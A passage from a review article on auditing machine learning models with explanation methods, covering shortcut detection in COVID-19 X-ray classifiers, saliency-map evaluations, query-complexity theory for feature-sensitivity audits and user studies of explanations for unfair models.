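| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Scores for models trained on Dataset I fell from 0.99 to 0.76, which cut their lead over guessing (0.5) by about half. Models trained on the supposedly cleaner data did no better. Its negatives came from one hospital and its positives from several, in different years, which apparently left enough differences for a model to exploit.

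A model's performance can drop at a new hospital for reasons other than shortcuts, and the auditors tested some of them. Performance also dropped for simpler models, which might be less prone to learning shortcuts. X-rays in scientific papers probably show unusually clear signs of disease, so the auditors also tried counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the performance gap remained.

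They then made saliency maps with a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, here COVID-negative X-rays, instead of using a single black image. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope. Many highlighted the marker that labels the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between the collections. Others highlighted arrows, image corners, the diaphragm or the shoulders.

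DeGrave and colleagues used a second method to look for differences between the positive and negative X-rays without using the classifiers. They trained a generative adversarial network to make negative X-rays look positive and the reverse. In this kind of model, one network alters images and another is trained to distinguish the altered images from real ones. The model made the lungs cloudier, which is a genuine sign of COVID-19, but it also added or removed side markers and changed the image borders. The classifiers' predictions usually switched when they were run on the altered X-rays. These X-rays work much like counterfactual explanations, although the method does not look for the smallest change.

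Neither method isolates the effect of the marker, so the auditors edited X-rays by hand. In one negative X-ray, swapping in the side marker from a positive X-ray raised the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about 50%. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. In another negative X-ray, the auditors moved the shoulders up to the top corners, where shoulders tend to be in positive X-rays. This raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120, too little to change the diagnosis but far more than most random patches did.

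The outside test showed that the models failed on X-rays from elsewhere, but not why. The saliency maps suggested reasons, but on their own they would have been weak evidence, because a reader who happened to see a few maps with highlighted lungs could have concluded that the models were sound. Janizek makes a similar point in an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the team worked, saying that the problems become clear only after looking at many images. The manual edits are the best evidence that the models used the markers, because they changed the marker and little else.

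The outside test can miss shortcuts that also work at the new hospital. Differences in how patients were positioned, for example, followed the same pattern in both datasets. Some of the remaining AUC of 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts, and DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance reflects real signs of disease. This is their strongest argument for using explanations even when a model passes an outside test.

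*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports a similar pattern for three published models. Each had an AUC above 0.93 on test data from COVIDx, a popular open collection, and did clearly worse on outside data. The models often focused on bones and soft tissue, according to a clinical review of 500 maps from Grad-CAM, a saliency method that highlights broad regions of an image. COVID-19, however, typically appears as haziness across both lungs.

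### A controlled test with a tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also help an auditor who, unlike DeGrave and colleagues, does not know what kind of fault to look for. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

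The researchers built the faults in themselves, so they knew the right answer. The main task was to sort children's hand X-rays into five stages of development, with 12,282 X-rays for training. The others were grading arthritis in knee X-rays and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task, they altered the training images of one class, such as all the hand X-rays of children just before puberty. They added a hospital tag reading "MGH" or a pair of vertical stripes, or they blurred the background. A person can easily see the tag and the stripes but will probably miss the blur.

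Altering the training images does not guarantee that the model uses the alteration, so they measured its effect with a spurious score:

$$P\bigl(f(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

Here *j* is the altered class, *x* is an image without the alteration and *x*⁺ is the same image with it. If a model assigns 100 untagged X-rays to stages other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag moves 90 of them to pre-puberty, its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as a shortcut model if its score was above 0.85. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three alterations.

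They then compared saliency maps with an index of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. There were three main measures:

- **Known signal** compares a shortcut model's map of a tagged X-ray with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- **Unknown signal** compares a shortcut model's map of an untagged X-ray with a normal model's map of it. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert an auditor.
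- **False alarm** compares a normal model's map of a tagged X-ray with a shortcut model's map of it. A high value is bad, because the normal model looks guilty.

These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Method | Known tag | Unknown tag | False alarm, tag | Known blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
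| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation (keeps only positive signals) | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

All four methods highlighted a known tag reasonably well but failed on the blur, even when the testers knew about it. A saliency map shows where the important pixels are but not which of their properties matters, so a reader could not tell from a highlighted background that the problem was its sharpness. The test did not include SHAP or LIME.

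The false alarms are a serious problem for auditors because they make a highlighted tag poor proof that the model uses the tag. In a further comparison, normal models' maps of tagged X-rays had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map, which highlights only the tag. The shortcut models' maps were not much closer, at 0.65 to 0.81. Guided backpropagation found the known tag best but also raised the most false alarms. Earlier research had shown that methods of its type produce much the same picture whatever the later layers of the network have learned.

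Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, had already found false alarms when testing models on photographs of doctors and nurses. They trained one model on only male doctors and female nurses, and another on balanced data. The biased model was 18 to 20 percentage points less accurate for female doctors than for male doctors, and for male nurses than for female nurses, while the balanced model's gaps were no more than about five points. Yet the Grad-CAM maps alone would hardly have distinguished the two models, since 19% of the biased model's maps and 16% of the balanced model's focused on a face, hair or another sign of gender.

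The unknown-tag results are harder to interpret. Three of the methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which counts as weak similarity, so the shortcut models' maps differed from the normal models' maps even with no tag in the image. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the maps do not reveal the shortcut. This seems right in practice, because an auditor usually has no normal model for comparison, and a map of an untagged X-ray cannot highlight a tag. But the figures alone do not establish this conclusion, and they would be easier to interpret alongside the similarity between two normal models.

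### Concepts and training examples

Concept activation starts with a concept the auditor chooses, such as the tag or the wrist. The auditor collects images that show the concept, and a linear classifier finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates these images from others. TCAV, the method Adebayo and colleagues used, then measures how often a shift in that direction raises the score of a given class.

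The researchers tested the three alterations alongside six parts of the hand that radiologists examine. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, and was less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps. Using the anatomical concepts alone, however, a statistical test could not distinguish the shortcut models from the normal ones, so an auditor who didn't think to test for a tag would find no sign of it.

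Training-example ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. It estimates how the error on a test image would change if a training image were given more weight in training. For a tagged test X-ray, the shortcut models' lists contained more tagged training images than the normal models' lists, so an auditor who chose such an X-ray and knew what to look for could notice the fault. This worked for all three alterations, including the blur.

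The ranking can also falsely reassure an auditor. A common check of its quality is the share of top-ranked training images from the same class as the test image. This share was higher for the shortcut models than for the normal ones, so the check made the faulty models look better.

### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other nothing. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

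| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led participants to reject the shortcut model. The explanations made participants more doubtful, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale. Participants who saw training examples also gave the normal model the same rating. Participants rejected the shortcut model only when they had both a warning and TCAV. Those who had a warning and saw saliency maps stayed neutral.

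A quarter of the study's participants were unfamiliar with machine learning, and none of the participants judged X-rays. A radiologist might spot a suspicious tag sooner than these participants spotted one in a picture of a dog, but might also ignore it because radiologists are used to seeing tags.

In the experiments, explanations could confirm a visible shortcut when the auditor already suspected it. None of the methods reliably revealed a shortcut the auditor did not know about, and saliency maps and concept activation did not reveal the blur even when the auditor suspected it.

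To confirm a shortcut with a saliency map, the auditor also has to choose an image that contains the suspected signal and explain the score of the class associated with that signal. In the hand X-ray example, the auditor has to explain the pre-puberty score for a tagged X-ray. A map of an untagged X-ray, or of the score for another stage, may show nothing unusual.

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a tag can test this more directly by pasting the tag onto some X-rays and counting how many predictions switch. This is the spurious score, and it needs only black-box access. Explanations would be most valuable for finding faults that nobody has thought of, but they did worst at this.

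The study by DeGrave and colleagues falls between the two cases. They suspected that the collections differed but did not have a complete list of the differences. Text on X-rays was an obvious candidate, because an earlier study had found that pneumonia models could exploit it. They seem to have noticed the position of the shoulders through the saliency maps. So auditors can use explanations to turn a general suspicion into a specific one, at least when the shortcut is visible, it appears in many of the images and they look at many maps.

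### Traces that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to how Adebayo and colleagues measured success. They argue that a similarity of 0.35 has no clear meaning and that a similarity between maps can't be compared with a result for concepts. When they applied the known-signal measure to saliency maps made of noise, the maps scored 0.965, close to the 1.0 for perfect maps.

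They asked instead whether explanations contain any trace of a shortcut, visible to people or not. In their test, a trained classifier takes the auditor's place. For each of three signals (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image) they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind and then had to say which kind of model had produced each explanation from the remaining 60. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, so 0.5 means guessing. The ranges below cover the three signals:

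| Explanation | Flat shapes | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps (integrated gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training examples | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concept extraction | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

Most surprisingly, for the 3D shapes, the classifier could identify a shortcut model at least 98% of the time even from saliency maps of images that did not contain the signal and belonged to classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these maps that a person might use.

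This does not contradict the earlier finding, because the two tests measure different things. The classifier was trained on 140 labelled models, half of which had the exact shortcut it had to detect. An auditor with one hospital model has no such training set. The shortcut was "unknown" only in that the classifier was not given its location. The classifier could also have reacted to any side effect of training on altered images, so its accuracy does not show that it located the shortcut. The images were also simple shapes, which are much easier than X-rays.

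The result suggests that a regulator with a list of common shortcuts could train its own faulty models and use their explanations to build a screening tool. The tool could catch faults too subtle for people to see, but only those caused by shortcuts on the list.

### Looking for the cause in the training data

A saliency map can highlight only what is in the image. Bacha and George (2025) demonstrate this limitation in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* with a model that distinguishes sheep from cows. They added a red square to the training images of sheep but not to the test images. The model learned to rely on the square and often classified sheep without one as cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal that the missing square had caused the error.

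Their method looks for the cause in the training images. Each training image pulls the model's weights in some direction, given by the gradient of the error. The method scores a training image by the cosine of the angle between its gradient and that of the test image:

$$S = \cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}},\ \nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}\bigr)$$

If *S* is close to 1, a training step that reduces the error on one image also tends to reduce it on the other. The method then calculates how *S* would change with each pixel of the training image and displays the result as a map. In the sheep example, the highest-scoring training images were sheep with red squares, and the map highlighted the square.

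Bacha and George also checked the maps on 1,000 pairs of small photographs. They kept only the 20% of a training image's pixels that the map ranked highest, and trained the model for one more step on those pixels. The error on the test image fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% instead.

The method can help confirm a shortcut even when the test image does not contain the signal, but someone still has to look at the map and recognise the square as a problem. Bacha and George planted the square themselves, in a bright colour, and did not test the method on medical images or with auditors who knew nothing about the square. The method also requires the training data, which outside auditors often cannot get.

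### Proposing suspicions automatically

If auditors can confirm a suspicion but have trouble forming one, software could supply the suspicions. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, published in August 2026, do this for models that classify text. Their procedure has four main steps:

1. A language model reads batches of training texts, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns that might act as shortcuts. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text, such as whether it contains the word "never".
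2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label, both in one part of the data and again in a separate part.
3. A screening test checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern and preserve the meaning relevant to the task. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the label falls consistently, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that it uses the pattern.

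The last step, rewriting the text, is an automated version of swapping the marker on an X-ray. It matters because a model may not rely on a pattern that exists in the data. In one task, the models decided whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The statistical tests left ten patterns, and rewriting confirmed that BERT, a widely used text model, relied on nine of them, while its successor RoBERTa relied on only six. Neither model relied on one of the patterns, although its odds of appearing with "contradiction" were ten times higher than with the other labels.

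Rewriting also guards against false alarms. For film reviews and similar texts, the statistical tests flagged words that predict whether the writer is positive or negative. The classifier is supposed to use these words, so they are not shortcuts. Rewriting confirmed none of the 13 patterns common enough to test as shortcuts.

On a third task, detecting toxic comments, many of the proposed patterns were mentions of particular groups of people. They covered six of the eight groups that human annotators labelled, but missed "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained BERT's final layer on data balanced across the confirmed patterns. The lowest accuracy for any group rose from 59% to 72%, about the same as an earlier study achieved with hand-labelled groups.

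Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa because earlier research had already established which shortcuts these models use, so the results are limited evidence that the procedure can discover unknown faults. They could check the proposed patterns against the known shortcuts, but the language model that proposed the patterns may have been trained on text describing those shortcuts. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, only 94 still deserved their original label. A rewrite also often removes several patterns together, so the measured effect of each is an upper limit. The procedure cannot find a shortcut that no short program can express, such as a writing style. Finding hidden behaviour in language models that generate text is harder still.

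Nobody has yet shown that the whole procedure works for X-rays, but parts of it exist. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* covers the statistical part. Each "detective" is a model that responds to one named shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If it can separate the positive from the negative X-rays in a dataset, the dataset contains that shortcut. This test found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx and none in three collections curated by medical professionals. Sharpness is close to the blur that saliency maps missed, so this approach can find a fault that people would struggle to see, provided that someone thinks to build a detective for it. An auditor could check whether a particular model uses the sharpness shortcut by sharpening or blurring some X-rays and seeing whether the model's predictions change.

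## How many questions an explanation saves an auditor

An auditor can test whether a lender's model uses postcode by submitting an application, changing only the postcode and submitting it again, much like pasting a suspected tag onto X-rays. This test needs no explanations, but it may take many queries if the postcode matters for only a few applicants. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022; journal version 2024) presents a theory of how many queries explanations can save.

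### The rules of the audit

A company holds a model. The auditor knows what kind of model it is, such as a linear model or a decision tree, but not its details. In each round, the auditor chooses an input, and the company truthfully returns the model's decision and an explanation of a type agreed in advance. At the end, the auditor says whether a particular feature can change a decision.

Two inputs form a pair if they are identical except in that feature. The pair is responsive if the model decides the two cases differently. The score *s* is the probability that a randomly drawn pair is responsive, so it is 0 if the feature never matters. Yadav and colleagues call this property feature sensitivity. A successful auditor must meet two conditions:

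- If *s* = 0, the auditor always answers No.
- If *s* > *ε*, the auditor answers Yes with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

Between 0 and *ε* either answer is allowed, because no fixed number of queries is sure to find pairs that can be arbitrarily rare.

Random testing meets both conditions for any kind of model. The auditor draws pairs at random and answers Yes as soon as one is responsive. If more than a share *ε* of all pairs are responsive, the chance of missing them all in *m* draws is below (1 − *ε*)^*m*, so the auditor needs about

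$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

pairs. Catching a feature that changes 1% of decisions, with 95% probability, takes 299 pairs, or 598 queries. For a feature that changes 0.1% of decisions, it takes about 3,000 pairs.

The table gives the worst-case number of queries, leaving out constant factors. The number of features is *d*.

| Model | What the auditor receives | Queries |
|---|---|---|
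| Any | Decisions only, for random pairs | (1/*ε*) log(1/*δ*) |
| Linear | Decisions only, for chosen inputs | *d* log(1/*ε*) |
| Linear | Decisions and anchors | *d* log(1/*ε*) |
| Linear | Decisions and closest counterfactuals | 1 |
| Decision tree | Decisions and decision paths | Number of nodes |

### One counterfactual for a linear model

Suppose a lender approves an application when 4*a* + 3*b* is at least 25, where *a* is income in tens of thousands of euros and *b* is years at the current address. The auditor knows the rule is a weighted sum but doesn't know the weights, and wants to find out whether years at the address affect the decision. An applicant with €35,000 and two years at the address scores 20, so the lender refuses.

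The auditor asks for the closest counterfactual, measuring distance in a straight line. The score has to rise by 5. The most efficient step points in the direction of the weights, (4, 3), because any sideways movement adds length without changing the score. The shortest step that reaches 25 is therefore

$$\frac{5}{4^2 + 3^2}\,(4,\,3) = (0.8,\,0.6)$$

The counterfactual is an applicant with an income of €43,000 and 2.6 years at the address. Because the number of years has changed, its weight cannot be zero, and the auditor answers Yes. If the lender had ignored address history, the closest counterfactual would have changed only income. The auditor needs only one query to be certain, however many features the model has.

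The counterfactual also reveals the line between approval and refusal, which passes through it at right angles to the step from the original application, so the auditor can now predict every decision. Yadav and colleagues call this partial learning because their auditor does not need the exact weights or threshold, but an auditor could still use it to copy the lender's rule.

The auditor answers Yes for any feature with a nonzero weight, even if the feature matters little. The score is at most a constant times the size of the weight, so a tiny weight means few responsive pairs.

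The proof also depends on measuring distance in a straight line. The measure that Wachter and colleagues suggested instead adds up the changes in each feature. By that measure, the step (0.8, 0.6) has length 1.4, while raising income alone by 1.25 has length 1.25. The closest counterfactual is then an applicant with an income of €47,500 and the same two years at the address, and the auditor wrongly concludes that address history is irrelevant. Short counterfactuals therefore suit customers but not this audit. Yes-or-no features cause a similar problem, because the proof allows fractional values that no real applicant has.

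### Anchors and decision paths

An anchor is a box around the input in which the model nearly always gives the same decision, such as "income between €30,000 and €40,000 and less than three years at the address". Its precision is the share of cases in the box that get that decision, and its coverage is the share of all cases that fall in the box. Yadav and colleagues' auditor tracks the weights that fit all the answers so far and chooses each query to rule out roughly half of them. They assume anchors have perfect precision, so the auditor can use other points in the box as labelled examples without querying the company.

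These extra examples may not help the auditor. Suppose the auditor knows that a model approves everyone above some income threshold, but not what the threshold is. If the model approves an applicant who earns €60,000, the auditor can already infer that it approves everyone who earns more. An anchor from €60,000 to €100,000 would be true and might cover many applicants, but it would add nothing. An anchor from €45,000 to €60,000 would narrow the search for the threshold.

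With several features, the worst case in the proof is a ray of points from zero through the input, and a linear model without a constant term must treat all of these points alike. Because a ray is not really a box, any true box would rule out at least a few more weights, but a thin enough box would save the auditor almost no questions.

For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of branches that led to the decision. If the feature is on the path, the auditor answers Yes. Otherwise the auditor changes a value so that the next query follows a path not yet seen. In the worst case, the auditor has to see every path, and a tree has about half as many paths as nodes.

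This procedure can return Yes when the right answer is No. A tree might split on sex and then refuse both men and women, so sex is on the path but no pair is responsive. Ordinary training can produce such splits, for example when the two branches have different estimated risks but both are too high. The auditor can fix this by changing the applicant's sex, querying again, and continuing the search if the decision stays the same. The worst-case number of queries stays of the same order, because an auditor who has seen every path knows the whole tree.

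### Average savings

Yadav and colleagues trained trees on three public datasets and ran the path auditor 1,000 times on each tree. The feature of interest was sex for predicting income and credit default, and the type of wilderness area for predicting forest cover. These are the average numbers of queries for the shallowest and deepest trees:

| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Nodes that use the feature | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
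|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
| Income | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 119 | 9 | 2 | 17 |
| Forest cover | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |

Decision paths cut the number of queries by a factor of roughly 5 to 33 across all ten trees tested. The largest absolute saving was for the applicant's sex, which rarely affected the decision. If each pair counts as two queries, an average of 905 queries means that changing it changed the decision in about one pair in 450.

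The comparison is somewhat unfair to random testing, which has the harder task of finding two different decisions, while the path auditor stops once the feature appears on a path. Every tree in the comparison used the feature, so the figures cover only audits that end in Yes. To answer No, the path auditor must see every path, which would take hundreds of queries for the larger trees. An honest company that has removed the feature would face this longer audit.

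Anchors also did better on average than in the worst case. With anchors, the auditor needed less than half as many queries on the income data and estimated the weights with a smaller error. But the anchors in this experiment were boxes of fixed size, from which the researchers took up to 30 points with the same decision as the query. A real anchor with perfect precision would have to shrink near the boundary between approval and refusal, so it might save fewer queries.

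### What carries over to a neural network

The one-query proof requires a linear model because it relies on the boundary having the same direction everywhere, and a neural network's boundary can bend. Suppose a network uses address history only for applicants who earn less than €20,000. The closest counterfactual for someone who earns €35,000 might change only income, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use address history.

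A Yes is more reliable than a No. If the closest counterfactual changes the feature, the auditor can restore that feature's original value and keep the other changes. The model must still refuse the resulting input, because it is closer to the applicant than the closest counterfactual. The two inputs differ in one feature and get different decisions, so they are a responsive pair. In the lender example, the model approves €43,000 with 2.6 years but refuses €43,000 with two years, which scores 23.2. This argument works for any model, and the auditor can confirm the result with another query.

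For a neural network, however, such a Yes may mean little, because the closest counterfactual may change many features by tiny amounts, and each would then count as sensitive. To learn how often a feature matters, the auditor has to go back to random pairs.

Yadav and colleagues also give a general strategy for other kinds of model. The auditor starts with a list of candidate models, repeatedly chooses the query guaranteed to eliminate the most candidates, and stops when all those remaining lead to the same answer. This works directly only if the list is finite. Yadav and colleagues also prove that if some method can learn a model exactly in *T* queries, an auditor can use that method to audit the model in *T* queries.

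*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents an algorithm that reconstructs decision trees and random forests exactly from closest counterfactuals. The algorithm queries the centre of a region, splits the region where the counterfactual crosses a boundary, and repeats until the decision is constant within each region. In the worst case, it needs 241 queries for two features with ten thresholds each, and about 52 billion for ten such features.

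In experiments by Khouna and colleagues on a dataset with five features, the number of queries their method needed grew more slowly than the size of the forest. But the company must be able to find the closest counterfactual within any region the auditor chooses. The auditor also ends up with a perfect copy of the model, which is why Khouna and colleagues present the method as an attack.

### Approximate counterfactuals

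Finding the closest counterfactual is computationally hard for combinations of models and for most single models, according to the survey *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026). The exceptions include decision trees and monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature can push the decision in only one direction. Most software therefore searches for a nearby input with a different decision, without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

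This makes the one-query audit unreliable even for a linear model. In the lender example, the software might return an applicant with €50,000 and two years at the address. The lender would approve this applicant, so the counterfactual is genuine, but the auditor would wrongly answer No. The software might also change an irrelevant feature, which would lead to a false Yes. The auditor can detect a false Yes by setting that feature back and querying again, but one extra query is not enough to check for a false No.

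Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove a more general limit. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the model's decision alone leaves possible. For trees of unlimited depth and for continuous functions in general, approximate counterfactuals are uninformative, because a flexible model can give the reported decision at that one point and behave in any way elsewhere. The closest counterfactual is informative, because every input nearer to the applicant must get the same decision. This rules out some responsive pairs near that applicant, but none further away.

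Günther and colleagues show that any finite number of approximate counterfactuals is still uninformative for these models, and that the same is true of SHAP values for trees of unlimited depth. Their result concerns what a recipient of explanations can rule out with certainty, so it does not conflict with random testing, which only has to be right with high probability.

Approximate counterfactuals and SHAP values become informative when the auditor knows that the model is simple, such as a tree of limited depth. A limit on how fast the model's output can change also helps if the company reports the output at the counterfactual. For example, if that output is 0.2 above the threshold and can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, the decision is the same everywhere within 0.4 of the counterfactual. A company could make its explanations more useful to an auditor by proving such a limit.

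The savings can also disappear if the auditor cannot trust the company. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows that just checking explanations for consistency can take an impractically large number of queries.

### Counting sensitive cases in tree ensembles

An auditor with white-box access can measure how sensitive a model is to a feature, rather than only asking whether it is sensitive. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that add up many decision trees. The trees' thresholds divide the possible inputs into regions where the model's output is constant. The paper's tool, XCount, estimates how many regions have a counterpart that differs only in the chosen feature and whose output differs by more than a set amount.

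In the experiments, XCount was set to estimate the true count to within 10% with 90% confidence. Given half an hour per test case, it solved 1,552 of 3,194, while the best rival solved 721. The models had 10 to 100 trees, and the feature could cross only one threshold at a time.

Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive in at most 1% of the input space. With a 10% margin of error, the estimate would have to be at most 0.9% to show that the model complies. The share of applicants in the sensitive regions could be higher or lower than 1%, because each region counts equally, whether it contains thousands of people or none.

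In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) address unrealistic inputs by searching for sensitive pairs close to the real data. They also prove that, even when each tree has only one split, deciding whether a sensitive pair exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Proxies and differences between groups

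Realistic pairs are better evidence against a company, but an auditor who uses them can miss a proxy. Suppose a model refuses applicants when at least two of postcode, surname and school point to a particular racial group, and all three always agree for real applicants. Changing only the postcode never changes a real applicant's decision, because the other two features still agree and determine the result. If the auditor instead draws every combination equally often, changing the postcode changes the decision in half the pairs, so the same model scores 0.5 instead of 0.

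Race is not an input here, so the auditor cannot form a pair that differs only in race. An auditor who knows the applicants' race can still measure the gap between racial groups' average scores, as with the lender that deleted race but kept postcode.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a way to measure such gaps while revealing less of the model. The auditor submits one applicant from each of two groups and learns only the difference between the decisions. The answer is 1 if the lender approves only the first applicant, −1 if it approves only the second, and 0 if it treats them alike. Over many queries, the average answer equals the difference between the groups' approval rates, however the auditor pairs the applicants. This protects the model only partially, because an answer of 1 or −1 reveals both decisions.

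The auditor can also break down the gap by a feature such as income to see where the gap is largest. Ajarra and Basu warn that this breakdown does not measure the feature's importance or causal effect. Their bounds on the number of queries again depend on knowing the kind of model.

In *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024) drop that assumption and use no explanations. They estimate how often a random change to the input changes the decision, a measure that includes XAudit's score as a special case. The number of queries grows roughly with 1/*ε* for this measure and with 1/*ε*² for a gap between groups, where *ε* is the allowed error. For an error of 0.01, these are 100 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

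*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) has a similar goal for language models that return a score for each text. It aims to use as few queries as possible to estimate the difference in AUC between two groups to within *ε*, with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The auditor needs the correct label and the group for each text, but no explanations from the model's provider.

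## What people notice when shown an unfair model

In the theory of query counts, the auditor knows what to look for and follows a fixed procedure to reach a Yes or a No. In practice, someone often has to read a page of charts and figures and decide whether to accept the model. Several experiments have given people this task with a model that the researchers knew was unfair.

### A model that failed every Black man

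In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model to predict who will pass the bar exam, which American law graduates take to become lawyers. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass, and it ignores grades. On the records of 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, it is right 93.7% of the time, but a model that passed everyone would be right 94.8% of the time. The rule against Black men therefore introduces about 220 more errors than it corrects.

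The researchers recruited members of the public online and split 83 of them at random into three groups. Each person judged whether eight candidates would pass, with the model's prediction in view. The groups saw different amounts of information:

- 28 people saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model.
- 27 people also saw statistics on the model's accuracy.
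- 28 people saw all of this, charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates with their real exam results.

All the information was correct, but none of it helped anyone judge whether the model was fair. People who saw the fullest page agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also averaged 25.3 on a trust questionnaire, compared with 16.8 for those who saw the shortest page.

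Participants also rated the model's fairness with respect to race from 1 to 7. The average was 3.9 in the group shown the shortest page and 4.8 in the other two groups, so accuracy statistics alone may make a model look fairer. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly.

Open questions about the model's performance and fairness let participants raise the problem themselves. Of the 28 people with the shortest page, 12 mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other groups. Nobody worked out the whole rule, but three people got part of it, and two of them pointed to race and family income.

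The experiment was limited by its small groups, participants who were not auditors, and a model cruder than most real ones. Each longer page also added a different kind of information, so the results cannot separate the effects of quantity and content. The score charts, for example, implied that the model used grades.

Correll and colleagues also deliberately left out feature importance, which would have revealed the model's unfairness. If half the candidates were men and 5% were Black, independently of sex, SHAP with interventional removal would assign −0.71 to race, −0.26 to sex and exactly zero to every other feature for a Black man. The experiment therefore tests explanations padded with irrelevant facts and provides little evidence about SHAP.

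### Do more faithful explanations help?

An auditor who gets feature attributions still has to understand them. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much understanding depends on the attributions' fidelity, which they call correctness, in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They showed 200 people with university degrees a series of wavy lines. Each line had a bump or a dip added at a random place, among natural ups and downs of similar size. A simulated AI labelled the line A for a bump and B for a dip, and a heatmap highlighted the part the AI had supposedly used.

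For one group, the highlighted stretch matched the bump or dip exactly. For the others, the researchers shifted the highlight so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with it. Participants predicted the AI's label for 20 lines and learned the answer each time, then predicted 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Overlap | Correct predictions | People who could describe the AI's rule |
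|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance, but the fall from 85% to 70% was statistically significant. Below 70%, performance could not fall much further because most people were already close to guessing. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the labels correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule.

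People were also poor judges of their own understanding. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 55% overlap, 37% still agreed, although their group did barely better than chance.

These percentages measure overlap on an artificial task, so they do not set a minimum fidelity for SHAP or LIME. The study also had no group without a heatmap. More importantly for auditing, the simulated AI always used the right rule, so Baer and colleagues did not test whether people notice a bad rule when a faithful explanation shows it.

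### Professionals who could see the bias

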